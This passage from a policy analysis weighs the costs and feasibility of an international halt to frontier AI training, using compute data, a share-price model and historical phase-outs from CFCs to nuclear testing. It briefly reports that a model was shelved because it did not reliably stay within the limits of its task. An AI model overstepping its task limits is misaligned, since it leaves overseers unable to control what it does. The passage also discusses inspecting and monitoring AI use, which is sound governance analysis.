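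Epoch AI found that the final training runs that produce finished models used a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A law that banned only large runs could let much of the research continue, because many experiments may be too small for it to cover.

Anthropic could probably sell much of the computing capacity that a pause in training would free. The company says customers want more computing power than it has, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than supply. Moving all of Anthropic's training and research capacity to paying customers would give them about 3.5 times as much computing power as they had in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 46 per cent between the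 second and third quarters. If demand for computing power kept growing at that pace, customers would be using all the extra capacity in about ten months, though growth would probably slow during a pause.

The chips on order are a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103bn a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Some of Anthropic's agreements are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so the final bill could be lower.

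The effect on computing worldwide would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five divided their computing power as Anthropic now does, their training and research would use at most about a third of the world's total.

### Would customers keep paying for old models?

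Some customers can move to a new model quickly, as the first users of Fable 5 did, but most presumably take longer. The figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus do not break revenue down by model, so it is hard to say how much of it shifts to each new release.

If only one company stopped training, it would probably lose customers within months. Epoch AI argues that a developer would struggle to keep an advantage if its models stopped improving, because models that run on a personal computer catch up in less than a year. Anthropic's growth is already less steady than its annual totals suggest. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but thezvi notes that growth slowed in the third.

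If every company stopped training, customers would have no better model to move to, but many could still find new uses for the models they had. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Better models must explain part of that increase, but the spread of AI use within each firm probably explains part of it too, and that spread could continue during a pause.

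Profits might suffer even if sales held up. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If competitors could no longer offer better models, they would have a strong reason to cut prices. That would benefit the insurer and hurt Anthropic's shareholders.

### Repairs that are also improvements

A model left in service needs upkeep. Its knowledge ends when its training data ends, and people keep finding ways around its safeguards. Companies can fix some of these problems without changing the model, by letting it search the web or by adding a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, but fixing others requires further training.

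The draft treaty leaves room for a good deal of training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of text, roughly three-quarters of a word). For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a run of 10²³ operations (FLOP) could cover about 167 billion tokens, or more than a million books. Even a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could cover more than 100,000 books.

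But a company could fill those million books with worked solutions to programming problems instead of recent news. Asking what the training is for doesn't help much either, because training meant to make a model safer can also make it more useful. Teaching a model to stop writing insecure code improves security, but it also makes the model a better programmer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Training that fixed this would make the model safer, but it would also make companies more willing to give it long jobs without supervision.

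Scher and colleagues leave many of these decisions to inspectors. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a company would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The 10²³ FLOP limit applies to each run, so a company might try to split a large improvement into ten runs just below it, but inspectors could refuse permission for the later ones.

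But an American company might then have to show a Chinese inspector the weakness it was trying to repair, and wait for approval while attackers exploited it. The technical body could approve some kinds of training by default, which might cover routine repairs. Each exemption also gives companies another category whose limits they can dispute.

### Progress without large training runs

Models can become more useful even if nobody trains a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments was probably higher. The size of the final run is therefore an unreliable measure of AI progress.

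Letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers can improve its answers. This takes more computing power per question, and a pause that covered only training would free up a lot of computing power. Barnett warns that longer reasoning might eventually make an otherwise safe model dangerous. If reaching that point took a great many chips, it might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors were already watching.

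Better surrounding software can also make a large difference, as Pentagon staff found when they could not build agents on their systems around the models they had. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts, so companies could probably keep building better agents around existing models.

A third method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model is usually less capable but much cheaper to run. Under the draft, a company could distil a model if the training run was small enough and, where inspectors had to approve it, used a permitted method. Distillation would cut customers' costs, but it would also make models that need only a few chips more capable, which matters if governments later have to control who runs them.

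Governments would have to decide how much to let companies improve existing models while training is paused. Allowing improvements would reduce customers' and investors' losses during the pause, but the models would keep becoming more capable.

### What a pause might do to share prices

Peter McCluskey, a stock-market speculator, has tried to estimate what a pause would cost investors. He says he built the model, published on his blog Bayesian Investor (2026), partly out of concern for his own investments. In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and AI advances at a fifth of its normal speed. Companies use some of the spare chips to run existing models. Training resumes in 2030, but regulation then holds progress to half its unregulated rate.

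| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 22.2% |
| 50% (central case) | 27.8% |
| 80% | 31.2% |

In the central case, shares in frontier AI companies immediately fall by 69 per cent, chipmakers' by 56 per cent and the largest cloud companies' by 34 per cent. Shares in companies outside AI fall by 12 per cent as nervous investors sell across the market, but recover almost completely within a year. By then the whole index is down 17.6 per cent.

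In this model, the length of the pause has little effect on the index, which falls by 27.5 per cent after a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent after a four-year pause. This is partly because most of the forecast loss of AI revenue comes long after the pause. Before discounting, the lost revenue totals about $543tn by 2040, with about 0.3 per cent of it in the two years of the pause and 70 per cent in the years from 2038 to 2040. McCluskey is mostly estimating the cost of slower progress in the decade after the pause. Shares would presumably fall less if investors expected development to resume at full speed, but he does not model that case.

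The revenue forecasts also depend on the strong assumption that, without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040. At that rate an economy doubles about every two years and eight months. If growth rose steadily from 3 per cent in 2027, the economy would be about eight times as large by 2040, compared with one and a half times at a constant 3 per cent. McCluskey says the 30 per cent figure reflects what he thinks markets would predict in 2028 more than his own forecast. But a pause can wipe out only the gains that investors have already built into share prices, so they have less to lose if they expect much less growth than he assumes.

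He publishes no results for lower growth, but he varies how central AI is to the economy. The index falls by 18.9 per cent if AI is one important technology among several and little of its value depends on new training, and by 35.9 per cent if AI drives most growth and much of its value depends on new training.

The model's figure for the implied loss of market value in the AI sector, $839.51tn, is plainly wrong, because the model values all the AI companies it covers at only $37tn before the pause. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's estimate of lost revenue in today's money. The model seems to have multiplied many years of revenue by a ratio meant for a single year, which would count the same money several times. The separate forecast of a $20tn fall in the index does not have this problem, but an error this large is a reason for caution about the model's other outputs.

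The losses could also be larger than the model estimates. Its value for the frontier companies just before the pause is $3tn, but Anthropic and OpenAI together were already worth about that much in November 2026. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, which would probably alarm investors more than a two-year limit.

A fall of 27.8 per cent would be more than twice the fall in November 2026. By Bivens's method, it would reduce American households' wealth by about $11tn and their spending by about $220bn a year, or 0.7 per cent of GDP. McCluskey expects "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken the pause, while voters worried about their jobs push the other way. There is little reason to trust his exact percentages, but shareholders could plausibly lose a lot even if every existing service stayed open.

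### When existing models are dangerous too

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought people could do little to bring superintelligence closer just by running the models of the time, so inspectors could concentrate on training and largely ignore what customers did. Barnett explains why that might not last. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could, either as it is or after modification, cause a catastrophe or substantially help build another model that could. Once such a model exists, people can do great harm just by running it, so a ban on training is no longer enough.

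OpenAI rated its Astra models "Critical" for hacking and "High" for improving AI, which suggests that this point may not be far off. Neither rating means that a model meets Barnett's definition, but both concern abilities that he worries about.

Governments would then have to control how people use AI. Inspectors could search for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or improving AI, or check that chips were running only approved models. If an insurer used AI to process claims, inspectors searching for forbidden work might have to read what its customers had written. AI companies already look for some kinds of misuse, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how much the companies catch.

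The limit of 16 H100s would probably be too high as well. Sixteen of these chips together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about 1,000. Somebody with an unregistered cluster could run one of the most capable open models. With a lower limit, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find.

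A government that acted late might still spare many users from disruption by permitting only older models. Programmers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 went back to an older model with little measurable harm. Firms that had spent years reorganising around a newer model would find switching back harder. If inspectors could not tell which model a data centre was running, they might have to shut down the data centre, and firms like the insurer would lose AI altogether.

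Permitting only older models would also fail to contain the danger if copies of the newer one had spread. Companies make many copies of a model during training, spread across different chips, and Barnett says nobody has found a way to prove that all of them are gone. Other developers might release a similar model. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If governments took longer than that to respond to the first dangerous model, people might already have downloaded an equally capable open one.

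## What earlier technologies show

Governments have withdrawn leaded petrol, coal power and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer after economies had come to depend on them, so dependence does not make a technology impossible to stop. But these withdrawals usually took decades. Governments stopped several other technologies before anyone depended on them, and most of those decisions took no more than a few years. This difference is consistent with the claim that waiting makes a halt harder, although the early cases were also easier in other ways.

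Researchers call the deliberate withdrawal of a widely used technology a phase-out. Governments phase out technologies through bans, taxes, performance standards or the removal of subsidies (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021, *From terminating to transforming*). Research on phase-outs is fairly new. *Deliberate decline* (Rosenbloom and Rinscheid, 2020) points out that climate research long focused on promoting cleaner technologies, although these don't displace entrenched ones by themselves.

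### Ozone, lead and asbestos

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. A few years later he helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Both products turned out to do serious harm, but countries phased out CFCs much more quickly than leaded petrol.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed this. The industry estimated that Americans owned about $135bn of equipment that relied on CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but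 governments soon tightened this to a complete stop by 1996, with a deadline of 2010 for developing countries. The protocol has halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had about a quarter of the market. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, it identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont put that work aside when the threat of regulation faded, then applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFC production, after nearly two decades of equivocating, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell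 and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to self-interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, American regulation looked likely anyway, and an international agreement would create a market for more profitable chemicals. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so a mistake would have done the company little financial harm.

Donors helped developing countries pay for the switch, and had pledged $5.14bn by 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

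Phasing out leaded petrol took about a century. Peter Newman, an Australian academic who campaigned against lead, describes the phase-out in *Technologies in Decline* (Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, 2023). Scientists knew that lead was poisonous before anyone put it in petrol, and by the late 1970s several studies had linked it to lower intelligence and worse behaviour in children. By then carmakers had designed engine valves around lead, and refineries were producing petrol that needed it. Octel, which made the additive, funded research that made the evidence less clear and told drivers that unleaded petrol might damage older cars.

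Governments' efforts to reduce smog, a different pollution problem, helped to break the deadlock. Carmakers could reduce smog with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the catalyst, so companies that sold cars with converters needed unleaded petrol to be available. The United States took its first steps towards removing lead from petrol in 1972, and Japan became the first country to finish in 1986. But many governments changed the rules only for new cars and let old ones use lead until they wore out. Algeria did not stop selling leaded petrol for road use until July 2021, although the World Bank had said in 1996 that the switch was cheap and technically possible for every car.

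Drivers could switch from leaded petrol about as easily as refrigerator makers could switch from CFCs, and probably more easily. The producers differed more, because DuPont could sell its CFC customers the replacement, whereas Octel had little to sell besides lead additives. Users need a substitute that does the same job, and a phase-out is much easier if the producers can make money from that substitute too.

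Of the three cases, asbestos shows most clearly that evidence of harm isn't enough to stop production. British factory inspectors reported its dangers in 1898, and Britain regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931, but world production kept growing until about 1977, when it reached nearly 5 million tonnes. The diseases can take decades to appear, so companies profited long before their workers fell ill. Other materials could replace asbestos in most uses, and Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999. The United States tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court struck down most of the ban two years later because the regulator hadn't shown that milder rules would fail. American producers retreated mainly because sick workers sued them. The companies had to compensate victims through courts and bankruptcy trusts, and received no compensation themselves. Other countries still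 mine more than a million tonnes a year.

### Coal in Britain and nuclear power in Germany

Britain closed its last coal power station on 30 September 2024, nine years after the government announced an end to coal power. Coal had generated about 40 per cent of the country's electricity as recently as 2012, but the industry had been losing political strength for most of a century. More than a million people worked in British coal mines in 1920, and the last deep mine had about 450 workers when it closed in December 2015, a month after the announcement.

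*Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) traces the decline of British coal from 1913 to 1997. Their later paper, *The destabilisation of existing regimes* (2013), attributes an established industry's decline to outside pressure, the industry's responses to that pressure, and a gradual weakening of commitment to the old way of doing things. By 2015 oil, gas and nuclear power had each taken markets from coal, and the miners had lost the strike of 1984–85. The government could then complete the phase-out with a carbon price, emission rules and a deadline, and owners received no special compensation for closing. Germany, which still had large mines, agreed in 2020 to pay two companies €4.35bn to give up lignite, a low-grade coal, by 2038, and promised the mining regions up to €40bn.

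Britain's nine-year coal phase-out is weaker evidence that a late halt to AI could work than it first appears. The phase-out came late in coal's history, after dependence had been falling for decades, whereas dependence on AI would still be rising.

Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power was more abrupt. Its 17 reactors supplied about 22 per cent of its electricity in 2010, and that autumn Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by 12 years on average. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima. Within days Merkel ordered a three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors. In June parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

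No German reactor had failed, and Bavaria's reactors were not at risk from tsunamis. The Fukushima accident mattered in Germany because opponents of nuclear power had been organising since the 1970s. They had their own party, the Greens, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Bruno Turnheim, in his chapter of *Technologies in Decline*, warns against explaining such changes by their most dramatic event, since years of less visible conflict usually come first. Merkel could return to a plan her predecessors had worked out, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would lead us to expect.

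The German state paid power companies about €2.4bn in 2021 over the nuclear phase-out. The constitutional court had ruled that the phase-out was largely lawful, but that the companies deserved compensation for some of the electricity they had lost the right to produce and for some investments. They had made those investments because the government extended reactor lifetimes in 2010, a few months before it reversed that decision.

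Governments can also reverse a phase-out. Swedes voted in a 1980 referendum to give up nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the target for completing the phase-out. Sweden closed two reactors but kept most of the rest, and in 2010 parliament voted to let companies build replacements. Rinscheid and colleagues use Sweden as an example of what can happen when a government bans a technology without doing enough to replace it.

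### Compensating slave owners

Parliament abolished slavery in the British Empire even though rich and well-connected people depended on it for their income. Abolition is relevant here for that reason, although slavery was a crime against the people it held captive and no technology is comparable in that respect. An organised campaign began in 1787. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in an act of 1833, which took effect the following year. The act legally freed about 800,000 people, but most had to keep working for their former owners without pay for most of the week until 1838.

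Slave owners received £20m in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending and around 5 per cent of national income. That was less than half of what official valuers thought the owners had lost. Some 46,000 people claimed a share, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

Historians disagree about whether the planters had already become too weak to resist. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the Caribbean colonies mattered less to its economy, which would make abolition similar to British coal. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. If he is right, abolition is the best example of a country giving up something highly profitable for moral reasons. Most historians now accept much of Drescher's economic evidence, though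 the planters were in a worse position by 1833 than in 1807.

Compensating slave owners seems to have worked in Britain because they were already losing the political fight over slavery. A rebellion by enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831–32, and the brutal reprisals that followed, had convinced many in Britain that slavery could not last. The Reform Act of 1832 had removed many of the parliamentary seats that rich men could buy, and more than a million people had signed petitions against slavery. The planters also did not control the government they lived under, whereas slaveholders in the United States had great power in Congress and governed their own states. President Lincoln offered to pay for gradual abolition in the border states in 1862, but none accepted, and slavery ended there only through civil war and its aftermath.

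### Stopping early

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. No company yet sold anything made this way, and scientists could work on other problems during the pause. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, was founded in 1976, and biologists requesting a similar pause then would also have had to deal with investors.

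Limits on editing human embryos have lasted longer. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after announcing in 2018 the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can screen embryos instead, so few people have had a strong reason to demand editing. That may be changing, since a few companies began raising money in 2025 to develop embryo editing.

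The American supersonic airliner had much more money behind it. President Kennedy announced the project in 1963, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was expected to build its own. By 1971 the government had spent more than $800m and airlines had reserved 122 aircraft. But when officials tested public reaction in 1964 by flying fighter jets over Oklahoma City, causing more than 1,200 sonic booms, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Critics also objected to the cost and, later, to the possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding.

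Boeing laid off thousands of workers. When supporters tried to revive the project two months later, the company said that restarting would cost at least another $500m, because it had already begun to disband its team. A halt can therefore become hard to reverse. The United States also stopped while its rivals carried on, and was not harmed by doing so, since airlines flew only 14 Concordes and lost interest in buying more. Nobody could be sure of that in 1971, but many already doubted that the aircraft would make money.

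In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts reviews three cases with much larger benefits at stake, based on research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Putting particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1tn to $10tn a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics committees rarely allow such trials. Korzekwa thinks one reason is that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong, but get little blame when they refuse something useful. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold, and because fewer were then built, the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

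Korzekwa admits that it is often unclear who would have received the benefits. If a vaccine company could not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, it was not giving up trillions of dollars, however much the world lost from the delay.

### Giving up weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and most countries later joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The military lost fairly little. Its advisers thought biological weapons were slow and hard to control, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because the treaty had no inspections, the Soviet Union could sign it while secretly expanding a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

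In 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same autumn. The protocol has no inspections, but armies gave up little by accepting it. It bans only weapons designed to blind, so they could keep bullets, bombs and the lasers they used to aim them.

The limits on nuclear testing resemble a training-only pause more closely, because countries stopped testing new designs while keeping the weapons they had. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to test only underground, after fallout turned up in milk and children's teeth. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but a 1996 treaty that would ban all such tests has never come into force. Seismometers can detect all but very small explosions from thousands of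 miles away. Laboratories now check old warheads with computer simulations, and the armed forces have kept improving the missiles that carry them.

An earlier pause on all nuclear testing began in 1958 without a treaty or agreed inspections. It ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series of explosions it had evidently prepared in advance. The present restraint isn't secure either, since President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

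### Conditions that recur

The entries below are judgements, and some could go either way. "Losers" means those who stood to lose a large part of their income or power.

| Case | Substitute available | Losers | Harm visible at the time | Compliance checkable | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987–2010 | Soon | Few | Yes | Yes | Developing countries |
| Leaded petrol, 1972–2021 | Yes | Few | Mostly in studies | Yes | None |
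| Asbestos, 1980s onwards | Mostly | Few | After decades | Mostly | Victims only |
| British coal power, 2015–24 | Yes | Few by then | Partly | Yes | None |
| German nuclear power, 2011–23 | Partly | Few | Abroad | Yes | €2.4bn to owners |
| Slavery in the British Empire, 1833–38 | Other labour | Thousands of owners | Yes | Partly | £20m to owners |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Other research | Few | No | Barely | None |
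| Human germline editing | Embryo screening | Few | One scandal | Partly | None |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Ordinary jets | Few | Noise only | Yes | Contractors' closing costs |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Other weapons | Few | Foreseen | Barely | None |
| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | Nuclear weapons | Few | Foreseen | No | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 onwards | Existing warheads | Few | Fallout | Mostly | None |

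Every case had a substitute, though often an imperfect one. Nearly every case also had few losers, which is surprising if small groups with a lot at stake organise best. Octel shows how long such a group can delay a decision. But when only a few companies stand to lose, a government can buy them out, or one of them may change sides. Advanced Science News' *Decline in carbon-intensive arrangements can help mitigate climate change* (2020), in which Rinscheid and Rosenbloom summarise their work, adds that successful phase-outs depend on supporting the affected workers and regions and on making investment in the alternatives less risky.

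Visible harm was less reliable in prompting governments to act. Germany acted after the Fukushima accident, nine thousand kilometres away, while governments tolerated lead and asbestos for decades after doctors had described the damage. The response seems to depend on whether people see the harm as one event with one cause. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite disasters from decades ago, but adds that nobody can easily steer the public's response. Chernobyl could have persuaded people to demand better reactors, but many opposed nuclear power altogether.

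Only four of the twelve cases involved payments to those who had to stop. Inspections mattered most where cheating would have given a rival an advantage. Without inspections, the Soviet Union broke its promise, though biologists kept theirs.

The early cases were much quicker. Biologists paused almost as soon as their colleagues asked them to, and campaigns against the airliner and blinding lasers succeeded within ten years. Ending CFC production in rich countries took 22 years from the first warning, ending slavery took 51 years from the start of the organised campaign, and getting rid of leaded petrol took about a century. Part of this delay would not apply to AI. Phase-outs are slow partly because people have to replace refrigerators, cars and power stations, but a company can stop training a model without replacing anything first. Germany switched off its oldest reactors within days,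 and OpenAI stopped training about as quickly in September 2026.

### What the sample leaves out

These cases are famous mostly because somebody succeeded. Prohibition in the United States (1920–1933) failed. Millions of people still wanted alcohol, they had no legal substitute, and anyone could make it at home. The world has also failed to reduce its overall use of fossil fuels. Jessica Jewell of Chalmers University told Lab Manager that earlier global studies found no cases of decline because worldwide use had always grown. She and her colleagues found some only by looking at individual countries. Britain could end coal power while other countries burned more coal, but halting AI in one country would not stop dangerous models from appearing elsewhere.

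Fame can also bias the sample the other way. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that we remember weapons that armies built and forget those they abandoned. His examples include a nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He has since listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper analysis. AI Impacts had investigated only three cases, and its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names 11 others it had not yet examined, including CFCs and human genetic engineering.

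The reasons for restraint are also hard to establish afterwards. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than petrol, which may be enough of an explanation. He thinks people too often assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But if an army gives up a weapon because it is useless, that is little evidence of whether it would give up a useful one. Early restraint mostly covered technologies with weak or hypothetical demand, so it was bound to look easy. Demand for frontier AI is no longer weak or hypothetical, since it already has hundreds of millions of users.

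### Could today's AI be the substitute?

AI meets some of the conditions in the table. Relatively few companies train frontier models, though they have many shareholders with assets to protect. Inspectors can find large data centres, although Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. Harm is becoming visible, but so far in separate incidents that companies have treated as fixable.

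Maas lists several features that helped countries give up a technology on their own, and thinks AI mostly lacks them. These technologies took a long time to develop, their payoff was uncertain, and nobody could sell a useful product along the way. One institution often controlled the whole project, or the public disliked the technology. AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another and sell each new model within months. Maas was writing in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Public dislike of AI now looks stronger than he assumed, but the other features apply to AI even less than they did then.

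Compensation on the British scale would be expensive but possible. If a pause cut the $3tn value of Anthropic and OpenAI by 69 per cent, as in McCluskey's central case, their owners would lose about $2.1tn. Compensating them for a little under half of that loss, as Parliament did for slave owners, would cost about $900bn, or 3 per cent of American GDP. Chipmakers, data-centre owners and lenders would also ask for compensation, which could multiply the cost. A promise of compensation would also make AI a safer investment and so encourage companies to build more before the halt. The German ruling suggests that a government would probably owe less if it announced now that it might halt training and that it would not compensate investments made after the announcement.

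A halt to training would stop AI models from improving, but people could keep using the ones they have. An insurer, for example, would not need to replace its model. The phase-outs in the table were less convenient for users because they all ended a use. Power companies had to build wind farms to replace coal, and drivers of some old cars had to fit new valves. The supersonic airliner is a closer comparison. When Congress cancelled it, passengers kept the jets they had. Most have flown no faster in the half-century since, and few seem to mind.

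Existing models would be a much worse substitute for AI companies than CFC replacements were for DuPont. DuPont could charge more for its new chemicals, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would go on selling old models that competitors could gradually match. Anthropic would also have more to lose, because models are nearly all of its business and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. Google and Microsoft, like DuPont, earn most of their money from other things, and might be the first to accept a halt that applied to everyone. Governments could make a halt more attractive by paying companies for safety research or for services built on existing models, which would give them something to gain, as the market for CFC replacements did for DuPont.

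Existing models also wouldn't satisfy people who are counting on better ones. Someone with an incurable disease may hope that a future model will help to find a treatment that today's models may not be able to find. Armed forces would accept existing models only if their rivals did the same. The history of limits on nuclear testing suggests that they might, but countries can detect a nuclear test on another continent by its seismic waves, which a training run doesn't produce.

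Substitutes for restricted technologies have sometimes caused new problems. The chemicals that replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use as well. Rinscheid and colleagues add that Britain's power system still relies on natural gas after moving away from coal, and that bans on the pesticide DDT coincided with large growth in overall pesticide use. During a halt to training, firms would probably keep reorganising their work around the models they were still allowed to use. If one of those models later proved too dangerous to run, an insurer that relied on it would have fewer trained clerks than when the halt began.

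## Which grows faster, the cost of stopping or the demand for it

A halt becomes more expensive as dependence on AI grows, but more people may want one as layoffs and incidents accumulate. A simple model can illustrate how the outcome depends on how fast the cost and the demand grow. Its numbers are invented, so it does not predict a date.

### A model of the two forces

In the model, a halt happens when political demand for it exceeds its politically weighted cost. Demand is the loss that voters and officials would accept to stop AI development. The weighted cost is the loss a halt would cause, with each group's share multiplied by its influence. A $10bn loss may count for more if it falls on a company whose chief executive can call the president than if it is spread across a hundred million households.

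Suppose cost starts at four times demand. Demand then doubles every nine months and cost every 12.

| Years from now | Demand | Weighted cost | Cost divided by demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 6 | 256 | 256 | 1 |

Suppose the cost of stopping is now four times the demand for it, and that cost doubles every 12 months while demand doubles every nine. Demand catches up after six years, and a halt then happens even though it costs 64 times as much as it would today. If we swap the growth rates, the gap keeps widening and demand never catches up.

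The number of months until they meet is

T = log₂(R) / (1/d − 1/c)

where R is the starting ratio of cost to demand, d is the doubling time of demand and c is the doubling time of cost. Small errors in d matter enormously. If cost doubles every 12 months, the two meet after four years when demand doubles every eight months, after ten years when it doubles every ten months, and after 22 years when it doubles every 11.

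Nobody has measured how fast the cost of stopping or the demand for it is growing. Polls don't supply the first rate, because they count people, not how much those people would give up. The share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good is already 55 per cent, so it cannot double. Neither the cost nor the demand is likely to grow smoothly for six years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview summarised by Wiblin, thinks people who doubt that countries could agree on restraint are assuming that the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. Gradual progress would make the dangers visible, which could make demand grow faster. But demand could also level off once most people inclined to worry are already worried.

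Even if demand overtakes cost, it may do so too late. A halt in year six would not help if somebody built an uncontrollable AI system in year three. The model of cost and demand also covers only the decision to halt, not whether the halt would hold. In Gan's example, if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China closed the gap in computing power during those six years, voters might demand a halt only after it had become much harder to enforce.

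### What an incident changes

Now suppose an incident multiplies demand by five, and the multiplier halves every three months as attention moves elsewhere. If it happens today, demand jumps from 1 to 5, which exceeds the cost of 4, and drops back below the cost about a month later. The same incident in a later year would have a different effect:

| Incident happens | Opening if demand grows faster | Opening if cost grows faster |
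|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| In one year | 2.1 months | None |
| In two years | 3.2 months | None |
| In three years | 4.3 months | None |

Whether to wait for a warning shot depends partly on whether the demand for stopping is growing faster than the cost. If it is, the period after an incident when a halt is possible gets longer every year. If the cost is growing faster, within 12 months an incident of this size will no longer be enough, and a halt would take a worse one.

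Congress took 17 months to write a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so a one-month opening would close long before it could write one from scratch. A president can move faster. One reader of Grace's *AI pause* saw the sudden order against Fable 5 as evidence that Washington could stop the largest laboratories almost immediately and work out the details later, including the terms with China. Another replied that an emergency order might come after the dangerous model existed, and that a preventive ban would still need a long debate.

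Preparation would help with both problems. A government with a draft order and a list of data centres could act within days. It could also reduce the cost of acting, for example by arranging credit for exposed lenders beforehand and guaranteeing that existing AI services would keep running. In the model, cutting the weighted cost by a quarter lengthens today's opening from about one month to nearly two and a half.

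The halt would then have to outlast the opening, which is easier for a law than for an order that a president can cancel as quickly as he issued it.

### How the forces affect each other

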